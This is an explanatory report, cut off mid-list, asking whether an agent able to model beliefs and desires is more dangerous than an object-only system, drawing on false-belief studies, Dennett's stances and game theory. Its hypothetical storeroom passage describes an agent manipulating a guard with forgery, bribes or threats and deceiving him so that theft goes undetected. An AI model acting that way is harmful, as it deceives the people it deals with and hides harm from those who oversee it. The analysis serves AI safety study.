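# Is a mind that can model other minds more dangerous than one that models only physical objects?

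## What is being compared, and what does "more dangerous" mean?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict what they will do. For example, someone who sees a woman search through her purse might conclude that she wants her phone and thinks it is in there. People use this ability to teach, console and work together. Because they also use it to lie, threaten and bargain, researchers in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm) have asked whether a machine would be safer without it, and a few have proposed building machines that lack it.

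The comparison is between two imagined agents with the same goals, computing power and knowledge of physics, chemistry and engineering. The mind-modelling agent can also represent what others believe and want. The object-only system predicts matter, machines and formal structures well but has no working model of beliefs and desires. Comparing them is useful because they differ only in the ability to model minds. Neither exists in pure form, and philosophers disagree about whether the line between minds and objects is real.

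### Theory of mind and how to test for it

The term "theory of mind" comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because inferring them makes it possible to predict things. Earlier work had shown that apes know a good deal about objects. Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees leapt to the spot where a swinging fruit basket would arrive. Premack's own chimpanzee Elizabeth recovered a lost ball by pulling in the blanket under it, gently enough that the ball stayed on. Premack and Woodruff wrote that the ape interested them less as a physicist than as a psychologist. The comparison in this report assigns each of those roles to a different agent.

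In their main experiment, Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. They paused each tape near its end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on one problem, in which the actor had to unload heavy cement blocks from a box. Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah understood what the actor wanted, but they admitted that this experiment alone could not settle the matter, since she might only have been completing a familiar sequence of actions.

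The false-belief test is the standard way round that difficulty. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified it into the version that most people now know:

1. A child meets two dolls, Sally and Anne, and shows that she can tell them apart.
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
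3. Anne moves the marble to her own box.
4. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.
5. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, to check that the child has followed and remembered the events.

A child who points to the basket passes. The test requires Sally's belief to be false, because if it were true, a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble is. Bloom and German (2000) explain that when the belief is false, a correct answer indicates that the child takes Sally's mental state, not the state of the world, to be the cause of what she does.

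Baron-Cohen and his colleagues gave the test to 61 children, all of whom answered the control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers passed both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children. The other 16 autistic children pointed to where the marble really was. When the experimenters repeated the story and the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, these children pointed to the pocket. This mistake matters here because any system with a perfect record of where objects are, but no separate record of where Sally thinks they are, would make it.

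Young children make the same mistake. According to Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022), replications and a meta-analysis confirm that children under four or five typically fail false-belief tests. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the same shift from failing to passing in children around the world. Researchers still disagree about whether infants already have some grasp of false belief.

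Neither passing nor failing the test is conclusive. Bloom and German warn that it is hard even for someone who understands that beliefs can be false, because a child must follow two characters through a story and remember two locations. Frith, Morton and Leslie, in *The cognitive basis of a biological disorder*, suspected that the few autistic children who passed had learned a rule that people who did not see a change act as if they do not know about it. This rule requires no notion of belief, and an object-only system could learn it too.

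Theory of mind also consists of several abilities. Preschoolers in North America and Europe usually grasp that people want different things before they grasp that people can be wrong. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed recent studies of chimpanzees and found solid evidence that the animals understand what others intend, see and know, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs. The object-only system in this comparison has none of these abilities, not even a grasp of desires, so it understands less about other minds than a chimpanzee does.

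### Orders of theory of mind

Beliefs can be about other beliefs, and the order of theory of mind counts how many levels deep an attribution goes. Sally and Anne supply an example of each:

- First order: Sally thinks the marble is in the basket.
- Second order: Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket.
- Third order: Sally suspects that Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket.

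An Anne who has the second-order thought knows that her trick has worked. A Sally who has the third-order thought has seen through it, and can go on acting fooled while she decides what to do. Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four steps before people become uncomfortable. (Some psychologists count differently. Frith and her colleagues call any representation of someone's belief "second-order", because they reserve "first-order" for plain facts about the world.)

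Skill at one order of belief attribution does not guarantee skill at the next. *The autistic child’s theory of mind* reports a follow-up with autistic children who could attribute first-order beliefs. Most of the difficulty returned when the questions moved to second-order beliefs. Later studies, summarised in Hodder Education Magazines' *A theory of mind*, found that many adults with Asperger's syndrome passed second-order tests, so the earlier result does not describe autistic people in general.

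### Three ways to predict one machine

The contrast between predicting minds and predicting objects does not depend on whether the thing is alive. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three strategies, or stances, for predicting behavior and applied all three to the same chess-playing computer.

From the physical stance, one predicts what the computer will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Dennett thought one could in principle trace the electrical energy from the keyboard through every circuit until a move came out on paper, but that nobody could do this in practice because the machine has too many physical variables. The physical stance is still the right one when the machine is unplugged or under water, because no other stance can predict a breakdown.

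From the design stance, one predicts what the machine will do from what its makers built it to do, ignoring the wiring. Anyone who has the program can work out the next move by following its instructions by hand, and the prediction holds as long as nothing malfunctions. By 1971, in Dennett's account, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

That leaves a human opponent with the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational player that has information about the board and wants to win, working out its best move, and expecting that move. The method fails if the program has a flaw that makes it play badly, or if the opponent is too weak a player to find the best move. Dennett claimed that the stance works, not that the computer really has beliefs and desires. He thought the same person could take the intentional stance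 to play against the machine, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

The object-only system has the physical and design stances but lacks the intentional one. This might matter little in chess, where the rules are formal, both players see the whole board, and a system with enough computing power can search through possible moves without attributing thoughts to anyone. Most of what people do isn't governed by formal rules like these.

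### The storeroom

Suppose a storeroom holds drums of a poisonous chemical. The door has a lock, and the guard beside it carries the key and can raise the alarm. Both agents have the same goal of getting one drum out of the building.

The two minds are equally able to open the lock. Either can work out the positions of the pins from how they resist a pick, calculate the force that will shear the bolt, or cut a copy of the key from a photograph. The lock responds only to force and shape, so it doesn't matter who is opening it or why.

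The guard is a different problem, but the object-only system still has some options against him. It can treat him as a warm, moving obstacle and log where he goes. After a month, it may have found that the obstacle leaves the door at two every morning for eleven minutes. It may also have found that the obstacle moves towards loud noises at the far end of the corridor. An outsider who saw the system make such a noise would take it for a clever distraction. The system can also put a screen between him and the door. It can even remove him by force, for instance with gas, because a human body is a physical system and both agents know its chemistry.

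The object-only system cannot work out how the guard will react to something unlike anything in its records if his reaction depends on how he interprets it. The mind-modelling agent can, so it could tell him that the drum is due for inspection and show a forged letter from his manager. It could guess that he is short of money and offer him some, or threaten to tell his employer that he sleeps on duty. It can also reason at the second order, about what the guard thinks a visitor wants. He will suspect that a stranger wants to steal something, so a visitor with a clipboard and a dull errand would arouse less suspicion. Most of these methods are manipulation, which means changing what someone believes or does by exploiting how they reason or feel, instead of giving them good reasons. The agent can also make an honest request, if there is a good reason to move the drum, by telling the guard what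 it is. If any of these methods succeeds, the lock offers little protection because the guard opens it himself.

Cuzzolin (2026) makes a similar distinction for real machines in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*. He argues that software that forecasts where a pedestrian will walk can extrapolate a path but cannot explain why the pedestrian is taking it. He expects theory of mind to help most in rare situations that past data do not cover, but says how it could do so is an open question.

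Experiments with hiding games show the difference between the lock and the guard on a small scale. *Out of sight or out of mind* distinguishes keeping an object out of sight from keeping information out of someone's mind, and reports that autistic children enjoyed hiding the object but missed the point of hiding the information. *Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports results from a game in which a child hides a penny in one hand and an adult guesses which. Ten children with learning difficulties and thirteen typically developing children concealed clues such as an open empty hand, but only two of the autistic children did.

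The experiments support the distinction between hiding a thing and hiding a fact, but they do not show that any group of people lacks a model of other minds. Bagnall, Russell and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, reviewed 28 studies and concluded that autistic people can and do deceive, though many find it harder than other people do and some may go about it differently.

### Four senses of "more dangerous"

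People who call one agent more dangerous than another may mean any of four things.

| Sense | What one would measure | In the storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| Greater power to cause harm | The harms an agent could bring about if it aimed at them | How many defences it can get past, and what it can do with the drum |
| Greater tendency to cause harm | How likely the agent is to do harm in practice, on purpose or by accident | How often someone gets hurt when it fetches a drum |
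| Harm that is harder to detect | How long people take to notice the harm and trace it | Whether anyone misses the drum before its contents do damage |
| Worse worst cases | The size of the greatest harm that has a real chance of happening | Whether the poison could reach one person or a town's water supply |

These can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the drum is leaking and both agents want it outside, where it can do no damage. The mind-modelling agent explains the leak, and the guard hands over the drum. The object-only system cannot explain anything to him. It treats him as an obstacle and may use gas if that is the quickest way past. Here the agent with more options does less harm. But if both agents want the drum to poison someone, the same social skill helps the mind-modelling agent do harm.

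Similarly, how easily harm is detected can vary independently of how powerful the system is. The next shift can find a sheared bolt, but a guard who believed the forged letter may write in his log that an inspector called, which makes the theft look like an authorized visit. An object-only system cannot represent anyone being misled, so it will not set out to deceive people. Its damage can still go unnoticed for physical reasons, as a slow leak does.

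Worst cases need separate treatment because averages don't show them. Suppose one agent injures ten people every year, while another injures nobody in 999 years out of a thousand and five thousand people in the remaining year, an average of five a year. The second agent has less tendency to cause harm but a worse worst case. Which agent a society should fear more depends on how well it could recover from the bad year.

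The comparison has to hold goals fixed, because ability and inclination can vary separately. In later tests of the chimpanzee Sarah, Premack and Woodruff filmed the banana problems again with two actors: Keith, her favourite trainer, and a man they called Bill, for whom she showed no affection. She could choose between a picture of the solution and a "bad" picture, which in most cases showed a mishap, such as the actor lying on the floor with cement blocks strewn over him. She picked the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith but only twice out of eight for Bill. She presumably understood the problems equally well in both cases, and what seems to have changed was the outcome she wanted. Premack and Woodruff added that choosing a picture of an accident is not the same as causing one. Ability and inclination vary separately in people too. Bagnall and colleagues describe one study in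 which autistic adults deceived a computerised opponent as successfully as other adults, and did so more often when deceiving was optional and raised their score. In another, some autistic adults described a moral and even physical aversion to dishonesty. Comparing a malicious con artist with a kindly engineer would therefore tell us much more about malice than about theory of mind.

Giving both agents the same goals also limits those goals to ones about the physical world, such as where a drum ends up. An object-only system cannot want to humiliate the guard or to spare him worry, since both aims refer to his state of mind. The comparison therefore leaves out cruelty and kindness towards the guard, although a real mind-modelling agent could have either.

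## How does predicting an agent differ from predicting an object?

Predicting the guard in the storeroom differs from predicting the lock in three ways. The guard's actions depend on desires and beliefs that nobody can see. He may change his plans if he learns what someone expects him to do. News can also make him move without the physical force needed to move the lock. All three differences have exceptions, which raise the question of whether agents are a distinct kind of thing or just things that people find easier to predict in a particular way.

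### Working backwards from actions to goals

Predicting where a ball will roll requires knowing its position and speed, the slope of the ground and the friction. What lies at the bottom of the hill doesn't affect the ball until it gets there. A man walking along a corridor is harder to predict because his direction depends on what he hopes to find at the end. Two men standing in the same spot and posture can walk off in opposite directions because one wants coffee and the other wants to go home.

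What objects do can also have hidden causes, such as the infection a doctor infers from a fever. Beliefs and desires are unusual among hidden causes because they are about other things and can be wrong about them. A man may walk to where a coffee machine used to be because he believes it is still there, whereas a ball's path depends on the actual slope.

In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published a method for inferring such causes, which they called inverse planning. A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and works out which goal would explain them. The work showed, as Orseau, McGill and Legg describe in *Agents and Devices* (2018), that a computer can infer a person's intentions automatically if it models the person as a rational planner. The method uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising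 a probability in the light of evidence:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought each goal was before seeing the action, and P(action | goal) is how likely someone with that goal is to act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers for each goal, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose a man stands halfway along a corridor with a coffee machine at the west end and an exit door at the east end. Based on the time of day, an observer estimates a 70% chance that he wants coffee and a 30% chance that he wants to leave. People usually walk towards what they want but sometimes turn back, perhaps to read a noticeboard, so the observer assumes that the man will step towards his goal nine times out of ten. The man takes one step east, towards the door.

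| Goal | Probability before the step | Chance of a step east | Product | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Get coffee | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

One step has raised the chance that he is leaving from 30% to 79%. A second step east would raise it to 97%.

This calculation assumes that the man knows where the coffee machine is. Suppose the machine stood beside the exit until last night, and there is an even chance he hasn't heard about the move. If he hasn't, he will probably walk east for coffee too. The chance that he steps east if he wants coffee then rises from 10% to 50% (the average of 10% and 90%), so the step raises the chance that he is leaving to only 44%. The observer has to consider goals and beliefs together, because the same action can point to different goals depending on what the man believes.

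The formula doesn't explain how the observer knows what someone with a given goal would do. Cuzzolin describes two rival accounts of how people work this out. According to theory-theory, they form generalisations about minds and test them against experience, much as scientists do. According to simulation theory, they imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires and ask what they themselves would do. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an If Anyone Builds It essay on two common mistakes about AI, takes the simulation view but warns that simulation works best on minds like one's own. Its example is old pulp magazine covers that show bug-eyed aliens carrying off beautiful women. The artists apparently imagined themselves in the alien's place and assumed it would share their attraction to women.

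### When the opponent learns of the forecast

Astronomers can publish the date of an eclipse a century ahead without affecting when it happens, but a person who reads a forecast of his own behaviour may do something else. The simplest case is the game of matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

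Suppose the matcher has a method for predicting from past rounds which side the mismatcher will show next, and the matcher shows that side. If the mismatcher discovers the method, he can run it too, show the opposite side and win. Any method that predicts a single side therefore fails once the mismatcher knows it and acts on that knowledge.

Most forecasts that give probabilities fail in the same way. If the method gives the mismatcher a 70% chance of showing heads, the matcher does best by always showing heads. The mismatcher knows this and always shows tails, so the true chance of heads is zero. The only forecast that stays correct after both players have read it is that each is equally likely to show either side. The mismatcher then wins half the time whatever he does, so he has no reason to depart from the forecast. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which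 no player could do better by changing his own strategy while the others keep theirs.

The forecast fails only because the mismatcher gains by defying it. A driver who learns that everyone expects her to keep to the right has a strong reason to do so, which makes that forecast more reliable. Knowledge of a forecast matters most where interests conflict, as between a thief and a guard.

### Can two reasoning players learn to predict each other?

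Two players who reason equally well might try to predict each other by simulation. If each knew the other's program, each could run it and choose the best reply. But the first player's simulation of the second would contain a simulation of the first, and so on without end. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in William Goldman's *The Princess Bride*. To work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned, Vizzini tries to guess what Westley expects him to guess.

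Players could instead learn about each other from experience, and in 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this can succeed. Their theorem, as Wyeth and colleagues set it out, concerns a game that the same players repeat forever. It assumes that:

- each player sees every past move and knows his own payoffs, though he need not know anyone else's;
- each player has beliefs about the others' strategies, treats those strategies as independent of one another, and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule;
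- each player always chooses the strategy that is best given his beliefs;
- each player's beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies that the others are really using.

Under these assumptions, the players learn to predict the course of play. With probability one, they eventually play almost exactly as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy alone. In matching pennies, if the players care mostly about the current round, each comes to show heads and tails about equally often, in an order the other cannot exploit.

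The last assumption, the "grain of truth", is hard to satisfy. Each player needs a list of strategies the other might use and chooses the best reply to it, so each list has to contain the other player's best reply. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

It is easy to find small sets of strategies that contain the best reply to their own members. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose the game is repeated, and take the set of strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect forever after. If a player is sure that his opponent is using one of these strategies, his own best strategy is also one of them. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016),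 in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that if the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may lie outside it. They call this typical, because an agent that learns by Bayes' rule usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is learning about.

Two later results suggested that no large set would work. John Nachbar's theorem of 1997 applies to repeated games that meet two conditions. No player has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does, and a player who has to commit to one action in advance can guarantee himself less than a player who sees the opponent's move first. Matching pennies meets both. Nachbar proved that in such games no set of strategies can have all four of these properties:

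- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- The set still contains a strategy after a simple change to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player can always find a nearly best reply within the set.

A deterministic matcher shows why these properties conflict. Suppose he follows the best strategy given his beliefs. Swapping heads and tails in his strategy produces an opposing strategy that beats him in every round, and the set contains it. If he learned to predict that opponent, he would change his play to match it. But he loses every round, so either he hasn't learned or his strategy was not the best one.

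Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 with a different argument. They added small random amounts, drawn from a continuous range, to the players' payoffs. A rational player randomises only when two actions are worth exactly the same to him, and the random amounts give an exact tie zero probability. So neither player randomises. If they had learned to predict each other, one would exploit the other's fixed pattern, and the other would respond. Foster and Young concluded that, for almost all such payoffs, the players neither learn to predict each other nor reach a Nash equilibrium.

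Leike and colleagues answered with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. Given a program and a probability, the oracle answers whether the program will output 1 with more than that probability. It must answer yes if the true chance is higher and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. Programs can consult the oracle about themselves, which would normally lead to contradictions. For example, a program could ask which of two outputs it is more likely to give, and then give the other one. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to give each answer with a 50% chance, so the program gives each output half the time. This is the same forecast that survived in matching pennies. The program has no beliefs or desires, so a system does not need a mind to act against a forecast about itself.

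If all players share one reflective oracle, the strategies that a program can carry out with its help include every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about that same set of strategies. Wyeth and colleagues explain why the earlier theorems don't rule this out. The set lacks Nachbar's third property because it contains random strategies that no deterministic strategy in the set can follow. Foster and Young's argument fails because the set is countable, and so can't cover every possible change in payoffs, and because the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, also report that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and they supply one.

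Players who do not know what game they are playing can still fail to find better strategies. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who are each convinced that changing strategy will bring them zero reward forever. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always shows heads. Either player could win every round, the matcher by always showing heads or the mismatcher by showing the opposite of the matcher's pattern, but neither tries because of what they believe about changing strategy. The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely he thinks it is, and acts for a while as though it were true. Players who do this explore enough to approach an equilibrium even in an unknown game.

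None of this gives a practical way to predict real opponents, because no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Programs can approximate some of these oracles ever more closely, but we can never know how close they have come. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share the same oracle, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike describes the solution as purely theoretical. He adds that players can reach an equilibrium without cooperating, since mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

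The theorems establish that knowing more physics will not remove well-matched opponents' uncertainty about each other, because each one's behaviour depends on the other's forecast. Ordinary opponents are easier to predict. As Wyeth and colleagues observe, someone who has noticed that her opponent in rock, paper, scissors usually chooses rock might naturally choose paper. She can keep winning until he notices.

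### Moving an agent with information

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a mouse on ice to show how information affects what an agent does. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way the other 25%. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, the probability is 30%.

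An experimenter who wants the mouse on the left can push it there, as she could push a ball. She can also put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse find out over several trials, after which it will begin to choose left by itself. If she moves the cheese without letting the mouse find out, it keeps choosing right and its success rate drops to 30%. The mouse's choice depends on what it has learned about the cheese, so a convincing false smell could also draw it left when no cheese is there. Kenton and colleagues represent this difference mathematically by separating changes that an agent knows about before it settles on a policy from changes that come afterwards. They add that humans are easy to inform of a change because one can simply tell them.

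The guard's response to a message depends on its meaning and on what else he believes. A warning of fire works whether someone shouts it, writes it down or translates it into another language he knows, but it fails if he has just heard that there will be a drill. Many machines also respond to information. For example, a computer unlocks when every character of the password is right, and an object-only system could find the password by trying every combination. Such a system could also calculate how the sound waves of a shouted warning will shake the guard's eardrum. But with no notion of meaning or belief, it would have to learn each wording and each circumstance as a separate trigger.

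### Dennett's Martians

In his 1981 essay "True Believers", Dennett explored how far physics alone could go in predicting people. He imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict human behaviour from the motions of particles, without ever thinking of anyone as having a belief or a desire. They can work out the closing value of the Dow Jones index days in advance.

Dennett argued that the Martians would still miss a real pattern in the world. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. He could have used other words, or another broker could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market. The Martians miss the pattern if they don't see what all these possible movements have in common.

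He also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They watch a Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the driveway and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only after calculating an immense number of physical interactions. The human's success with so little calculation would look like magic to the Martian.

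A Martian of this kind could manipulate people without knowing what manipulation is. It could calculate the effects of every sound it might make to the storeroom guard and choose one that would lead him to hand over the drum. The object-only system's disadvantage therefore depends on limits to its computing power and its knowledge of the guard's brain. Any system that people could build would have both limits, so the disadvantage is real, but it could shrink as computing power grows.

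Dennett held that the line between agents and objects depends on both the world and the predictor. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance towards something, but how well their predictions then turn out is an objective fact.

### Two formal tests for agents

Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of how a system behaves. A "device" follows a table of reactions to its inputs, and an "agent" chooses actions that serve a goal. Each explanation gives the observed behaviour some probability. If the observer starts out thinking that both are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

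P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The test used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation covered every rule that picks a direction based on the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. Under the agent explanation, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons and usually took a shortest route. The scores below measure how surprising the behaviour is under each explanation, so lower is better. A gap of one point means that the behaviour is about 2.7 times as probable under the explanation with the lower score.

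| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with 92% probability |

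The straight run to the magenta balloon favours the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. The method is limited because it must return one of the two explanations even when neither fits well, as with the random walk.

Orseau and colleagues stress that the result is subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power. They also show mathematically why Dennett's Martians can manage without the agent explanation. If an observer doesn't care how long a calculation takes, describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by only a fixed amount, the length of a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. But an observer who used that program would in effect have a model of goal-seeking.

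*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds. Kenton and colleagues raise two deeper objections. First, when a system has very few possible behaviours, no explanation can be much shorter than a plain description of what it did. Second, the method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so a lucky result could be classed as purposeful. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as something that wanted to stop it.

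Kenton and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their procedure applies this test through experiments. The experimenter changes where the cheese usually is, lets the mouse find out, and sees whether its choices change. She then arranges things so that the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up. If the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location, she can conclude that it had been choosing for the sake of the result. She can also tell goals from means. The mouse adjusts to how slippery the ice is, but only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so the cheese is the goal and the position is a means to it. Kenton and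 colleagues prove that the procedure identifies agents correctly under assumptions that few real systems meet. Among other things, every agent must always act optimally, and the experimenter must be able to change every relevant part of the system and make the agents aware of the changes.

An experiment can settle whether something adapts, but *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that this test's result also depends on how the observer builds the causal model. The model must include "mechanism" variables, which represent the rules that govern other variables, and Kenton and colleagues don't define what counts as one. In the mouse example, essentially the same model contains an agent with these variables and none without them.

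### Thermostats, chess engines, markets and pathogens

The two tests give different results for simple machines such as thermostats. For Orseau and colleagues, a thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so by their test it is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

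Kenton and colleagues argue that for most AI systems that learn by trial and error, the training process is an agent but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer adapts once training has stopped. Orseau and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion about a part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that chooses moves without looking ahead. Describing it as a mechanism takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its play well. This answer may be more useful for deciding how to predict a system, but the one from Kenton and colleagues matters more for deciding whether the system will adjust when circumstances change.

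A chess engine can be predicted from its goals, as an agent can, but like a planet, it does not react to predictions about it. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost the first game of his 1996 match against IBM's Deep Blue but won the match. In an account quoted in If Anyone Builds It, he explained that he had avoided giving the computer anything concrete to aim at. "I could figure out its priorities and adjust my play", he wrote, and the computer could not do the same to him. Kasparov could therefore predict the engine from its goals, but it could not have reacted to a forecast of its moves, because it received chess positions and no information about what he expected. Someone with an exact copy of a deterministic engine could announce every move in advance, and the engine would still play it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov a year later, so an opponent can be formidable without responding to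 predictions.

Markets react to forecasts more strongly than most individuals do. If a trusted analyst announces that a $50 share will be worth $60 tomorrow, traders buy at once and the price rises today. News that contains no forecast also moves prices, even though a market has no single mind. An object-only system would have trouble predicting the effect of unfamiliar news on a market, as it does with the guard, because the price depends on how traders interpret the news.

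Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic respond only to the drug itself, so announcing which drug a hospital will use next year has no effect on them. Individual bacteria may not adapt at all, since resistance can spread because resistant bacteria leave more offspring. By the standard that Kenton and colleagues apply to thermostats, the bacteria together with the process of evolution might still count as an agent. Even so, an object-only system could predict them well, because mutation and selection are physical processes that it can model without attributing beliefs to anything.

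## How much does modelling other players gain in a contest?

In repeated matching pennies, a player who models her opponent can win every round or lose every round, depending on the opponent. Suppose the matcher always shows the side the mismatcher showed last time. A mismatcher who works this out shows the opposite of her own last move and wins every round. Then she meets a new matcher, who models her. He reasons that she expects him to copy her last move, so she will switch sides each time. He shows the same side she does, and she loses every round.

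The copier used no theory of mind, the mismatcher used first-order theory of mind, and the new matcher used second-order. Higher orders soon repeat earlier moves. Suppose the mismatcher's last move was heads. The copier shows heads, so she answers with tails, and the second-order matcher also shows tails. A third-order mismatcher would foresee this and show heads, so a fourth-order matcher would show heads too, as the copier did.

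A player could also beat her more simply by keeping a record of her moves and noticing that she alternates, without considering why. A fair measure of what theory of mind adds therefore has to compare players who use it with players who only remember past moves.

### Simulated players of different orders

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) made this comparison in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, using simulated players in four games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

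| Game | Rules | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Three moves, each beaten by one other | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a tie |
| Elemental rock-paper-scissors | Five moves, each beaten by one other | The same |
| Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock | Five moves, each beaten by two others | The same |
| Limited Bidding | Each player has tokens worth 1 to 5 and plays one per round for five rounds, and the higher token wins the round | Rounds won minus rounds lost, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 |

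The zero-order agent resembles the object-only system. It records what its opponent has done, predicts that the opponent will keep playing the same way, and plays the best reply. A first-order agent also works out what it would do in the opponent's place.

For example, suppose an agent estimates from his records that his opponent will play rock with 50% probability, paper with 30% and scissors with 20%. From this alone, he would play paper, which has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. But his opponent has been watching him, and he estimates that she expects him to play rock with 40% probability, paper with 50% and scissors with 10%. Her expected payoffs would then be −0.4 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.1 for scissors, so he predicts that she will play paper. If he has 90% confidence in this kind of prediction, he gives it 90% of the weight and his records 10%, which puts the chance of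 paper at 93%, so he plays scissors. His confidence then rises if she played paper and falls if she didn't.

Higher-order agents repeat this process at greater depth. Each agent also has a learning speed that sets how much weight it gives to the latest round, from 0 (it never learns) to 1 (it remembers only that round). De Weerd and his colleagues matched each agent against an opponent one order below it, at many combinations of speeds. They averaged the scores over 500 series of 20 games, or 50 series of 50 games for Limited Bidding.

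| Orders compared | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| First against zero | Wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.1, and wins almost every round if both learn fast | Wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
| Second against first | Wins by slightly less | Wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.12, with a score 0.13 lower than in the row above |
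| Third against second | Wins by a small margin, but a fast learner can lose to a slow one | Scores above 0.1 only if the opponent never learns |
| Fourth against third | No advantage, and the faster learner wins | No advantage, and most contests end level |

The returns might have stopped at the third order merely because rock-paper-scissors has only three moves to predict. Elemental rock-paper-scissors tested that explanation by offering five moves, and the third-order agent still won by only a small margin. The cause seems to lie in how the lower-order player reacts to being outguessed:

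1. Both agents start by playing from their records. Both find that first-order predictions come true, so both begin to play at the first order.
2. Second-order predictions then start to come true, and both agents move up again.
3. The second-order agent now has no model that fits her opponent. All her predictions fail, she loses confidence in them, and she drifts back to playing from her records.
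4. The third-order agent drops down to exploit this. She recognises what he is doing, and her confidence returns.

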